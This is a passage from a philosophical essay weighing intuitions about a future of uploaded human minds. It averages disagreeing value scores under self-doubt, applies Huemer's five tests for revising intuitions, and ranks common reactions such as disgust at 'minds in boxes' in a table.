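Suppose one person scores the upload future at 0.01 on the gamble scale and another scores it at 0.9. Each then decides that there is a 50% chance that her judgement is worthless, in which case she treats every score from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with an average of 0.5. The first person's expected score rises to 0.255 and the second's falls to 0.70. They still disagree, but the gap has halved, and the first can no longer call the upload future a near-total loss. Treating every score as equally likely is also a guess, and a different guess could change both expected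 scores.

Critics can reasonably doubt that human minds are the best possible use of matter without picturing an alternative. But how much better an alternative could be depends on how much we would value minds we can't imagine, and the critics find that as hard to judge as everyone else does.

Huemer offers five questions for deciding whether to revise an intuition. Does it conflict with firmer and widely shared ones? Can we explain how a bias would produce it? Are there several independent arguments against it? Does it lack support from other intuitions or from a theory? Is there a natural explanation of why the opposite would be true? No single answer is decisive. Applied to the main reactions to the upload future, together with the other tests, they suggest a rough order:

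| Reaction | How well it survives | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is bad if an upload is in agony | Very well | It concerns one mind and a familiar evil, and almost every moral view agrees |
| It is worse to be surrounded by people who only seem to love you | Fairly well | We judge ordinary betrayals the same way, though the experience machine studies leave its strength unclear |
| There is probably something better than human uploads | Fairly well | It doesn't require us to picture the better thing |
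| A varied universe is better than one of copies | Uncertain | Boredom and the usefulness of variety could explain it |
| More happy people make a better world | Uncertain | It is plausible for small numbers, but survey answers shift and nobody can test it at 10^54 |
| The better thing is a hundred times better | Poorly | It depends on extending our values far beyond experience |
| Happy human societies everywhere must be nearly the best | Poorly | The apes, the treadmill and the reversal test all count against it |
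| Minds in boxes are simply revolting | Poorly | Unrelated kinds of disgust predict it, and it can vanish when we change the starting point |

Horror at "minds in boxes" is worth examining before dismissing it, because the phrase combines several complaints. Someone who feels it can imagine changing one detail at a time: giving the uploads real friends, telling them the truth about where they live, letting them leave, and keeping a few million galaxies untouched. If the horror remains after all these changes, and she is sure the uploads are conscious, she is probably reacting to the word "box". If one of the changes removes it, she has found a specific objection, which may be a good one.
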